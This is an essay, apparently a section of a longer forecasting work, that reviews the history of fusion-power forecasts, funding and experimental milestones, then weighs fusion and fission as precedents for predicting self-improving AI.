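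This limits what optimists can claim about 2046, but many of them now forecast nearer dates. The usual objection to long-range forecasts doesn't apply to someone who expects automated AI research in 2027 or 2028. For them, the record of short-range forecasts is more relevant. Forecasters have usually been too cautious about benchmarks, and even the *AI 2027* team failed to foresee how much AI would speed up research by November. Clark's forecast, OpenAI's target and METR's question about a threefold acceleration will all be settled by the end of 2028.

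## Seventy years of fusion-power forecasts

People who doubt forecasts of self-improving AI often bring up fusion power because the dates forecast for it began to arrive in the 1960s. The record is messier than the standard joke that fusion is thirty years away and always will be, partly because forecasters promised different things.

### What a reactor has to do

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei. The easiest fuel is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Their nuclei repel each other and join only if they collide at great speed, so the fuel must be extremely hot. At these temperatures it is a plasma, a gas whose electrons have come loose. The fuel must also be dense enough for frequent collisions, and it must hold its heat long enough for the reactions to release as much energy as was used to heat it. The usual measure of progress is the triple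 product, which is the density multiplied by the temperature and by the time for which the fuel holds its heat. Neither density nor time can make up for fuel that is too cold. Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, calculate that even perfectly insulated fuel would need to reach about 50 million degrees to keep itself hot. Density can, however, make up for time. A tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that confines plasma with magnetic fields, holds a very thin plasma that must keep its heat for around a second or more. A laser machine compresses a pellet of fuel to an enormous density for less than a billionth of a second.

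A fusion experiment reaches breakeven when it releases as much energy as was put in, but researchers usually count only the energy that reaches the fuel, or the target that holds it. A power station also has to run its own heaters, magnets and pumps, and sell the remaining electricity at a price people will pay.

A hypothetical plant shows how far apart these goals are. It heats its plasma with 50 megawatts, but its heaters waste half the electricity they draw, so they need 100 megawatts. Its turbines turn 40% of all the heat into electricity.

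| Fusion power divided by heating power | Fusion power | Electricity generated | Left after running the heaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 MW | 40 MW | −60 MW |
| 4 | 200 MW | 100 MW | 0 |
| 10 | 500 MW | 220 MW | 120 MW |
| 20 | 1,000 MW | 420 MW | 320 MW |

The plant in the top row has reached breakeven at the fuel but still can't power its own heaters. Wurzel and Hsu think practical power will probably take an energy gain of at least 20 in magnetic machines and 100 in laser machines. They also warn against judging a design by energy gain alone, because cost and public acceptance matter just as much.

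### From Bhabha to ZETA

In August 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha opened a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva by predicting that people would control fusion within two decades. He said the technical problems were formidable, but that less than fifteen years had passed since Fermi's reactor first released energy from fission (IAEA, 2008). TIME's *The Atomic Future* reported that some scientists at the conference found him highly optimistic, and that he replied that he was being conservative. Lewis Strauss, who ran the US Atomic Energy Commission, called fusion a long-range project. At the next Geneva conference, according to Modern Power Systems, Bhabha told a reporter that it would now take "twenty minus two" years.

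By then, fusion researchers had already suffered their first public embarrassment. In January 1958 John Cockcroft, the head of Britain's atomic research laboratory, told the press he was 90% certain that a machine called ZETA had produced controlled fusion. He had detected neutrons, which fusion reactions give off. One newspaper announced "a sun of our own". Within months the ZETA team had to withdraw the claim. Most of the neutrons had come from a small number of nuclei that electric fields in the unstable plasma had thrown together at high speed. The plasma as a whole was much too cold for fusion. According to figures in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025), its temperature was about a million degrees, and its triple product was about eight million times lower than the one planned for ITER, the large international reactor under construction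 in France.

Cockcroft was more careful that September. He agreed with a colleague that breakeven might well take ten years, and that finding out whether an economic power station was practicable would take at least another ten. Edward Teller, who had worked on the hydrogen bomb, expected it to take longer. An IAEA official wrote privately that industrial fusion was very far away, if any of the existing approaches would work at all. Not all experts of the 1950s promised fusion in twenty years, though people mostly remember the ones who did.

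In *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program*, Rowberg (2000) traced US forecast dates for fusion power through four decades of congressional committee reports. The table combines some of his dates with others from the period.

| Forecast | Due | Years ahead | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhabha, 1955: controlled fusion energy | 1975 | 20 | Missed |
| Cockcroft, 1958: breakeven | about 1968 | 10 | Missed |
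| Atomic Energy Commission, 1967: proof that fusion is feasible | 1977–78 | 10–11 | Missed |
| Atomic Energy Commission, 1971: the same, given enough money | 1980 | 9 | Missed |
| US fusion plan, 1976: a demonstration power plant | 1998 | 22 | Missed, without the money |
| Congress, 1980: a demonstration power plant | 2000 | 20 | Missed, without the money |
| Department of Energy, 1984: practical fusion power | 2024–34 | 40–50 | Still open |
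| Department of Energy, 1990: a demonstration power plant | 2025 | 35 | Missed, without the money |

Turchi (2022), in *Fusion power's future*, draws on sixty years in the field to propose a replacement for the joke. The reactor has been as many years away as the research was old, so after ten years of research it was ten years away. This fits parts of the table rather well. The American programme began in 1951, so it was 25 years old when its forecast put a plant 22 years away, and 33 years old when its forecast put one 40 to 50 years away.

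### The plan that came with a price list

The 1976 forecast deserves more attention than the others because it stated its conditions. *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan*, from the US Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), set out five funding paths and estimated when each would lead to a demonstration plant.

| Path | Demonstration plant | Total cost from 1978, in 1978 dollars |
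|---|---|---|
| I. Research at an arbitrary level | "might never be built" | not given |
| II. Moderate growth | 2005 | $16.2 billion |
| III. Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| IV. Accelerated | 1993 | $14.8 billion |
| V. Maximum effort | 1990 | $20.1 billion |

Path IV is cheaper than path II because the laboratories would reach the goal twelve years sooner and avoid paying for those years. ERDA used path III as its main example. It also warned that the dates depended on how the physics turned out.

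Congress took up the idea in 1980, passing a law that set 2000 as the date for a demonstration plant. Dean (2004), in *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program*, describes this as a 20-year, $20 billion effort that the government never carried out. The next table compares path III with the money Congress provided, converted to 1978 dollars using Rowberg's inflation figures.

| Year | Path III | Actual | Share |
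|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | $410 million | $325 million | 79% |
| 1982 | $755 million | $322 million | 43% |
| 1986 | $794 million | $231 million | 29% |
| 1990 | $746 million | $173 million | 23% |
| 1995 | $1,041 million | $168 million | 16% |
| 1998 | $654 million | $99 million | 15% |

From 1978 to 1998 the programme received about $4.5 billion, or 29% of the cost of path III. Its funding matched the slower path II for two years, then fell below it, and totalled about 40% of what path II required over the whole period.

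ERDA's 1998 date depended on funding that never came, so it would be unfair to count it as a failed forecast in the way that Bhabha's 1975 date was. There are still good reasons to think it was too optimistic. The plan allowed $800 million (about $2 billion in 2000 dollars) for an experimental tokamak reactor that would generate net electricity. ITER will generate no electricity and will cost several times as much, even after adjusting for further inflation. The estimates were also unstable. Three years after the plan, the Department of Energy told Congress that it could have a plant running by 2000 for $11.9 billion in 1981 dollars, or about $9 billion in 1978 dollars. Allowing for the money path III would already have used by then, the estimated cost had fallen by more than a third, although nobody had yet built any of the big machines.

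### What the machines achieved

The experiments improved even as the forecast dates slipped. In the late 1960s Soviet physicists announced that their tokamaks held heat much better than any other device, and laboratories around the world switched to the design. The Soviet T-3 had a triple product of 2.0 × 10^16 in 1969 (in thousands of electronvolts, times seconds, per cubic metre). In February 1995 the American TFTR reached 7.9 × 10^20, about 40,000 times as high. The triple product had doubled roughly every 1.7 years for 26 years, slightly faster than the number of transistors on a chip. Nuclear News (2002) reports that the fusion power produced in laboratories rose 100-million-fold in twenty years, to more than 10 megawatts.

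The trend then stopped, and no tokamak has beaten TFTR's triple product in the 31 years since. Had it continued, some machine would have reached ITER's planned level around 2000.

This was mostly because nobody built the next machine. A larger plasma loses its heat more slowly, so for decades researchers had made progress by building bigger tokamaks. The next one was going to cost billions. The United States cancelled two planned successors to TFTR, closed TFTR in 1997 and left the ITER project the following year. ITER's other partners had a design but could not agree to build it. Researchers kept running the existing machines, but for other purposes, such as preparing for ITER.

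The record also makes TFTR look slightly better than it was. Its plasma was about 500 million degrees, hotter than a reactor would need, and the extra heat raised the triple product more than it raised the fusion output. Europe's JET, in England, produced more fusion power per unit of heating power in 1997 with a lower triple product. Even so, Rowberg puts the best gain from the large tokamaks at only about 0.6.

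In October 2023, JET's last experiments with deuterium and tritium set a record for the energy from a single fusion experiment, at 69 megajoules, up from 59 in 2021. The 69 megajoules equal about 19 kilowatt-hours of heat, roughly what an electric car uses in 100 kilometres. The experiments were designed for long, steady pulses rather than a high gain, and JET released only 37% as much energy as its heaters supplied.

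The first fusion experiment to reach breakeven used a laser. On 5 December 2022, the National Ignition Facility in California fired 2.05 megajoules of laser light at a target and produced 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy, a gain of 1.5. This was 64 years after Cockcroft suggested that breakeven might take ten years, and about 12 years after the facility's own target date. By May 2025, eight of its shots had passed breakeven, and the best had a gain of 4.13.

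All of these gains count only the light that reached the target. The lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid, so the 2022 shot released about 1% as much energy as the electricity used. Gilinsky (2024), in *What’s fueling the commercial fusion hype?*, complains that the US energy secretary left out this electricity use when she announced the result as a step towards commercial fusion within a decade. He is right that it matters for a power station, but the facility is mainly for weapons research, and its builders did not design the lasers to be efficient. Newer lasers would waste much less energy. A power station would still need a far higher gain, and it would have to fire several shots a second, whereas the facility takes hours to prepare for each one.

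### Why it has taken so long

People in the field mostly blame a lack of funding. In *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away* (2026), Paz-Soldan, who directs Columbia University's fusion research centre, writes that fusion received less than the critical amount of funding for much of its history. Funding roughly followed the price of oil, surging in the energy crisis of the 1970s and collapsing when oil became cheap again. He thinks the programme then stagnated for twenty years because nobody was paying to solve all the remaining problems.

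The budget figures support him for the 1980s and 1990s, as does the fate of MFTF-B, an American magnetic fusion machine. Beautiful Public Data's *The Mirror Fusion Test Facility* describes how 300 people gathered on 21 February 1986 to celebrate its completion, after nearly a decade and nearly a billion dollars. The government shut it down the same day, and nobody ever switched it on. *Reflections on Fusion's History* (Conn, 1999) argues that outside events caused all of fusion's big upturns and downturns, and that scientific success alone never brought a lasting increase in support.

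The first forecasts, by Bhabha and Cockcroft, were wrong because plasma is much harder to hold than anyone had hoped, not because money was short. Plasma kinks, ripples and leaks heat across magnetic fields, and physicists had to develop a new branch of physics to understand how. Fission was a misleading guide because Fermi's pile worked at room temperature, while a fusion experiment has to control matter hotter than the centre of the sun before it can produce much energy. More money in 1955 would have paid for more experiments like ZETA and perhaps brought the tokamak a few years earlier.

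It is also a poor explanation for the delays in the two biggest projects of recent decades. The National Ignition Facility had billions of dollars from the weapons budget and was still 12 years late. Thirty-five countries have supported ITER since 2006. According to Gilinsky, its completion date had slipped from 2016 to 2025 by early 2024, and its cost had risen from $6 billion to about $22 billion. Later that year the project announced another schedule, and Wurzel and Hsu now list its full-scale results for 2039. These dates don't all refer to the same milestone, since ITER was always going to run for some years before using tritium. Still, if the new schedule holds, the experiments ITER was meant for will come 54 years after the summit at which Reagan and Gorbachev backed the idea.

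Turchi blames the size of the machines. He points out that engineers used to tell the same thirty-year joke about electric rocket engines, which now drive hundreds of spacecraft. Those engines were small enough to build, test and rebuild quickly, so their designers learned from frequent failures. A fusion researcher may see only two or three generations of large machines in a career. The slow pace also makes the funding problem worse, because a budget cut halfway through a twenty-year project can waste the whole project.

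Fusion researchers may have promised early dates to get funding. They had a reason to. In the early 1970s the Atomic Energy Commission told Congress that it could prove fusion feasible by 1980 with enough money, and Congress gave it more than it had asked for. Rowberg thinks the mood changed in the 1980s, when Congress realised that a commercial plant was several decades off. But postponing a date did not always reduce funding. In 1974, when the Commission moved its demonstration plant from the mid-1990s to the late 1990s, Congress responded by approving a larger budget and telling it to hurry up. Oil was expensive in 1974 and much cheaper by 1986, so it is hard to tell how much the promises affected the budget. The desire for funding may explain why the dates were too early, but it doesn't explain why the work took so long.

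I think the physics caused most of the delay before 1970, and a lack of money caused most of it between 1980 and 2000. Since then, slow and enormous projects have probably caused more delay than either.

### Late 2026

ITER is still under construction, and JET has closed. No fusion plant has ever supplied electricity to a grid. As of August 2026, the National Ignition Facility was the only machine to have passed breakeven, even counting only the energy delivered to the fuel, according to *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026).

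Shankland writes for Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an American company that expects its tokamak, SPARC, to be next. Wurzel and Hsu list SPARC's results for 2027, but the company had earlier hoped to run it by the end of 2025. SPARC's magnets use a newer type of superconductor that can produce much stronger fields, so the machine can be far smaller than ITER and still have a projected triple product almost as high. If it works, it will directly answer Turchi's complaint about size. SPARC's minimum goal is a gain of 2.

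Commonwealth Fusion Systems is already planning a power station called ARC. In June 2026 it published five peer-reviewed papers on the plant's physics (Proctor, 2026, *CFS Publishes Papers Validating Physics of ARC Fusion Power Plant*). It has also applied to connect ARC to the grid in the 2030s (Tyler August, 2026, *Less Than 10 Years?*). In July the company announced that it had raised another $1 billion, for a total of $4 billion (Commonwealth Fusion Systems, 2026). A chart that Paz-Soldan reproduces shows private funding across the industry rising from around $1 billion in 2020 to roughly $7 billion in 2024.

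Paz-Soldan says that researchers now talk of a "decadal timescale". He means that there is a credible path to pilot plants if the money continues, not that fusion will arrive in exactly ten years. He bases this on the new magnets, the laser results, private investment and a decision by American regulators to treat fusion plants less strictly than fission reactors. As the head of a fusion centre, he has an interest in the funding he asks for, but he is more careful than Bhabha was and, like ERDA, he states what his forecast depends on.

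Gilinsky, a physicist and former nuclear regulator, thinks it is absurd to expect fusion power within a decade. He argues that governments have accelerated projects such as the Moon landings only when engineers already had the main parts working on a smaller scale, and that nobody yet knows what a working fusion power station would look like. He also doubts that private investment is strong evidence of progress. A former energy secretary said the $5 billion invested by then gave him confidence, but the investors had presumably got theirs from fusion physicists.

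Gilinsky underrates the tokamaks when he writes that none has come close to net energy gain, since a gain of 0.6 is fairly close after starting from almost nothing. His objection to the timetable is stronger. SPARC will test whether the fuel in a compact tokamak can release more energy than is used to heat it, but it will not generate electricity. Even if SPARC succeeds in 2027, ARC will still have to make its own tritium, survive years of neutron bombardment and run reliably enough to pay for itself. One reader who replied to Gilinsky thought price would be the problem that fusion could not overcome. A fusion plant that uses its heat to make steam needs much of the same expensive equipment as a coal or fission plant, and it would have to compete with solar panels, whose price fell by half in 2023 alone.

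## Whether fusion is a fair precedent for self-improving AI

Fusion's long delay is evidence about AI only if the things that delayed fusion could delay AI too, and people who make the comparison don't always check whether they could. In *Perpetually 5 to 10 Years Away*, Chambers (2026) expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) to stay the same distance off forever, "like nuclear fusion", and fairly complains that nobody agrees on what AGI means.

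### The argument from fusion's advantages

A LessWrong post from the early 2020s, *AGI is at least as far away as Nuclear Fusion*, makes a better case. It argues that AGI is no closer than commercial fusion and probably much further away. It says that scientists fully understand the physical laws behind fusion and agree that an existing blueprint will work, and that a worldwide consortium has tens of billions of dollars to build it. By its account, nobody agrees on the rules underlying AGI, most experts think the existing blueprints will fail at any size, and the largest projects cost tens of millions.

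This argument is stronger than the usual joke about fusion because it rests on advantages that fusion had and AI lacks. Fusion researchers had a clear goal and could measure how close they were to it, yet they were still decades late. By this argument, AI should do worse because it has no theory and no agreed measure of progress.

One reader replied that experts keep expecting fusion too soon and AI too late. The author answered that people have been too optimistic about thinking machines since Charles Babbage. The author was right about the era of Simon and Minsky, who expected far too much, and the reader was right about recent years, when most forecasters have expected too little.

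Another reader thought that funding mostly measures political success, and that any budget comparison should set ITER's cost against everything AI researchers spend on chips while ITER is being built, rather than against a single training run. This reader also denied that scientists agree tokamaks will supply useful energy. The author guessed that 99% of people who had studied fusion thought a tokamak could pass breakeven. Both claims can be true, because breakeven is well short of useful power.

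A third reply cited the European railway network that Hitler planned in the 1930s, with rails three metres apart, about twice the standard gauge. It needed no new science, but nobody built it, while people did go to the Moon. A technically sound plan is therefore weak evidence that a project will be completed.

Another reader pointed out that uncontrolled fusion has worked in bombs for about 70 years, and that only controlled fusion is hard. AGI might resemble the bomb, because it would keep going once somebody achieved it. On the other side, the same reader argued that fusion happens by itself in every star, while nobody has observed intelligence anywhere but on Earth.

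As of late 2026, neither technology exists, so the post's conclusion is still unsettled, but two of its three premises have failed. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year, while *Fusion-Pilled for the Wrong Reasons* (Dumb Ape, PhD, 2026) puts worldwide funding for fusion at a little over $2 billion a year. The gap is enormous, even though revenue and investment are different things. The blueprints also scaled much further than the post expected. The premise about theory still holds, but AI advanced quickly without a theory, so the post probably gave theory too much weight. It also overstated what fusion researchers knew. In 1955 they had the basic laws but did not understand how plasma leaks.

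The post's forecast about fusion is harder to score. It gave less than even odds that fusion would reach "positive energy" by 2035, ITER's target date at the time. The National Ignition Facility reached that goal in 2022, but only if we exclude the electricity that ran its lasers.

### Where to measure the threshold

Fusion and self-improvement both have a threshold. A reactor has to release more energy than it takes in, and in the simplest models a research loop needs an *r* above 1. A project can improve a great deal and still be below its threshold, and outsiders can easily mistake the improvement for reaching it.

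MindLounge's *Why there's a fusion 'breakthrough' every year, but still no power plant* (2026) gives a recent example. On 8 October 2026 the Canadian company General Fusion announced a "world first" after heating plasma in its machine to about 12 million degrees, roughly a quarter of the temperature that even perfectly insulated fuel would need to keep itself hot. Two days later the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory announced a paper that headline writers called a "shortcut to fusion energy". Both stories were true, but neither brought a power station closer in a way customers would notice.

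Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, works out the equivalent for AI. He defines a reproduction number,

R = χ × *a* / σ

Here *a* is how strongly better AI raises the productivity of research, χ is the share of that gain that survives reviewing, testing and training to reach the next model, and σ is how quickly research gets harder. Small gains grow from one generation to the next if R is above 1 and fade if it is below. Suppose *a* is 1.5 and σ is 1. If 60% of the gain survives, R is 0.9. If the lab then checks its AI's work more efficiently, so that 80% survives, R rises to 1.2 even though the model is no more capable.

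In Burtsev's simplest model, more chips or staff speed up progress but leave R unchanged. A rich lab can therefore advance very fast while still below the threshold, and a lab just above it may look ordinary. METR's finding that Anthropic had doubled its pace doesn't show whether the company has crossed the threshold.

The answer also depends on what counts as the system. Counting more of a fusion plant makes the threshold harder to pass, because the total then includes inefficient lasers and pumps, but counting more of the AI industry can make it easier. Burtsev shows that several labs can pass the threshold together when none would alone, if they learn from each other. For example, if each of two labs gets 0.7 from its own improvements and 0.4 from the other's, the pair has an R of 1.1. Anyone who announces that AI is improving itself should therefore say whether they mean one lab or the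 whole industry. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also asks people who make such claims to specify how much of the work humans still do, and where.

### Speed, customers and tools

The clearest difference between the two fields is the length of a design cycle, which is a few months in AI and a large part of a career in fusion. In Burtsev's model, this length limits how fast a loop can grow after it passes the threshold. However much research a lab does, the growth rate can't exceed ln R / τ, where τ is the time an improvement takes to appear in a successor. If R is 1.2, a gain takes at least 3.8 cycles to double, which is 1.9 years with six-month cycles but 57 years with the roughly fifteen-year generations of large fusion machines.

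AI companies also have something to sell before they reach their goal, because a model that does nine-tenths of a programming job is worth paying for. A reactor that gets nine-tenths of the way to breakeven supplies no electricity, so fusion researchers had to depend on government money for decades.

The most important difference for self-improvement is that AI can work on its successor. A tokamak supplies data for the design of the next one, but it can't help build it. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, which gives AI a feedback loop of a kind fusion research never had. People dispute how much this speeds up the research, so it would be circular to treat it as proof that the loop will sustain itself.

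These advantages might not last. Tokamaks also improved rapidly for decades, until the next machine became too expensive for anyone to build in time to sustain that pace. If each new AI model needed a much bigger data centre than the last, AI companies could also face longer development cycles and nervous investors. For people who extrapolate AI trends, this part of fusion's history is a better reason for concern than the joke.

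### Always 25 years away

Forecasters who always say fusion power is 25 years away can be consistent, even if they sound incompetent. Suppose fusion has a 1-in-25 chance of arriving each year, whatever happened in earlier years. The expected wait is then 25 years in 1955, and if fusion hasn't arrived by 1980, it is still 25 years. Physicists describe radioactive atoms in the same way, since an old atom is no more likely to decay tomorrow than a new one.

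But the same model makes a long delay unlikely. The chance of 70 years without success is (24/25)^70, or about 6%, if the yearly chance of success is 1 in 25, and 49% if it is 1 in 100. The delay is therefore evidence for the lower yearly chance. The last column of the table is for someone who began 90% sure that the yearly chance was 1 in 25 and gave the remaining 10% to 1 in 100.

| Years without success | Likelihood if the yearly chance is 1 in 25 | Likelihood if it is 1 in 100 | Expected further wait |
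|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 33 years |
| 25 | 36% | 78% | 40 years |
| 50 | 13% | 61% | 51 years |
| 70 | 6% | 49% | 62 years |

The forecast that fusion is "always 25 years" away is too optimistic even by its own record, because a forecaster who learned from the delay would have moved the date back by more than a year each year.

Turchi's version of the joke, in which the remaining wait equals the age of the research, is close to a real statistical rule. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule starts by treating every possible yearly chance of success as equally likely. After *n* years of failure, it gives even odds of success within another *n* + 1 years.

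AI research is about as old as fusion research, so Laplace's rule would give both fields roughly seventy more years. But the rule uses only the time elapsed, so its estimate would be the same whether a field was improving every month or had stopped work.

The 6% figure has a similar weakness, because it is calculated as if every year were a serious attempt, including those when the American programme was badly short of money. If only half of the 70 years count, the chance of no success rises to 24%, which is too high to justify rejecting a model.

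Forecasts for AI and fusion have also moved in opposite directions. Between 1976 and 1984, the expected wait for fusion in American forecasts rose from 22 years to 40 or 50. In AI Impacts' surveys, the expected wait for machines that can do every task fell from 45 years in 2016 to 24 in 2023. The survey answers are only opinions, but the expected wait doesn't usually shrink like this when a field is stuck.

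### Fission as the opposite precedent

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, read about the speech in a newspaper. In *Reminiscences* (1968), he recalls thinking of the nuclear chain reaction soon afterwards while crossing a London street. If some element gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed, a large enough lump could keep the reaction going. Fermi's team had a working reactor nine years later.

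Szilard, however, didn't know which element to use. He suspected beryllium, partly because a published figure for the mass of helium was wrong. He wanted to test all 92 elements but couldn't raise the £2,000. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent, since he couldn't make the process work.

A few weeks later Szilard heard about Otto Hahn's discovery that uranium splits when it absorbs a neutron. He borrowed $2,000 and rented a gram of radium, and in March 1939 he and his colleague Walter Zinn detected the extra neutrons in one afternoon. Until that winter, fission had looked rather like fusion does now. The principle was sound, but years of attempts had failed and experts were sceptical. One discovery removed the main obstacle, and nobody could have predicted when it would come.

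Physicists could then calculate the threshold. Fermi worked out that his pile would cross it between the 56th and 57th layers, according to *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), one of Yudkowsky's posts from his debate with Hanson. No one can calculate a comparable threshold for AI. The post itself calls the analogy inexact, because neutrons repeat the same reaction while a self-improving AI has to find a new improvement each time.

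Crossing the threshold also did not make the reactor useful. On its first day it produced half a watt, according to the Nuclear Museum. Turning the result into a weapon took the $2 billion Manhattan Project, which Argonne National Laboratory calls the biggest national investment before the Moon landings.

*Failures in technology forecasting?* questions how much anyone should conclude from this episode. Rutherford's remark provoked Szilard, so the timing was no coincidence. Fermi famously dismissed the chain reaction as a "remote possibility" in 1939, but when a colleague pressed him, he said he meant 10%, which may have been a sensible estimate. *Advent calendar #23* (2011) adds that Rutherford was talking about firing protons from an accelerator, and was right that this would never be a worthwhile source of energy. The historian John Jenkin suspects that Rutherford was trying to discourage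 people from pursuing a weapon he feared.

These points defend Rutherford better than they support the sceptics. One reader of *Failures in technology forecasting?* replied that if dismissing an idea can inspire someone to prove it possible, technology is even harder to predict than the story suggests. Another observed that four years before Fermi ran the first reactor, he thought a chain reaction was probably impossible. Even if his estimate of 10% was reasonable, he was the leading expert and still lacked the information that would have settled the question.

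People also use fission to support a separate claim, that AI will arrive abruptly. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, notes that nobody in 1940 had made an explosive twice as powerful as TNT, and that by 1945 the best was 4,500 times as powerful. That jump came from switching from chemical to nuclear energy, with nothing in between, rather than from chain reactions, which older explosives also used. Grace sees no obvious equivalent in AI.

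### Which precedent to use

Bhabha faced the same choice in 1955, and he went wrong by taking fission as his guide to fusion. Fission must have seemed an excellent reference class, since both technologies drew energy from the nucleus and many of the same scientists worked on them.

A precedent is useful if the causes of its outcome are also present in the new case. Fusion was late because plasma behaved worse than expected, money ran short, and the machines became huge and slow to build. AI companies have plenty of money for now, and short development cycles. They could still meet an obstacle as hard to overcome as plasma's behavior, plausibly the difficulty of getting AI to choose worthwhile research. Fission moved fast because only one discovery was missing, the decisive test was cheap, and a government at war paid for the rest. AI has cheap tests and rich backers, but nobody knows how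 many discoveries are missing, or whether any are.

AI research is closer to fission than to fusion in its working conditions, so the usual fusion comparison is a poor guide to how quickly researchers can test ideas. But the unknown obstacles are a good reason not to treat fission as the default either. *Analysis of key AI analogies*, which examines seven popular comparisons, including fission, argues that no precedent matches AI closely and that relying on just one makes people overconfident.

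Both cases are also famous because they are extreme, and people remember whichever one supports their point, fusion as a cautionary tale or Rutherford as a warning about complacent experts. UnHerd asks what a layperson in the 1930s should have believed, when Rutherford dismissed atomic power and the equally eminent Frederick Soddy took it seriously. A precedent chosen in hindsight would not have helped that person. A large collection of old forecasts avoids hand-picking, but it includes many technologies that have little in common with AI.

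Fusion gives good reason to discount a date that depends on a step nobody has tried. For self-improving AI, that step is several generations of models, each helping to build the next, with staff and chips held fixed. The same caution applies to fusion's new dates. TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026) reports that Helion Energy still plans to supply Microsoft with electricity by 2028, the year OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher.

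Fusion's history doesn't support the idea that self-improving AI is impossible, because fusion did reach breakeven. It took 64 years, though, when Cockcroft had predicted ten. If forecasts for automated AI research were off by the same factor of 6.4, a twenty-year forecast would become 128 years, and the two-year forecast that some people inside AI companies now make would become about thirteen.
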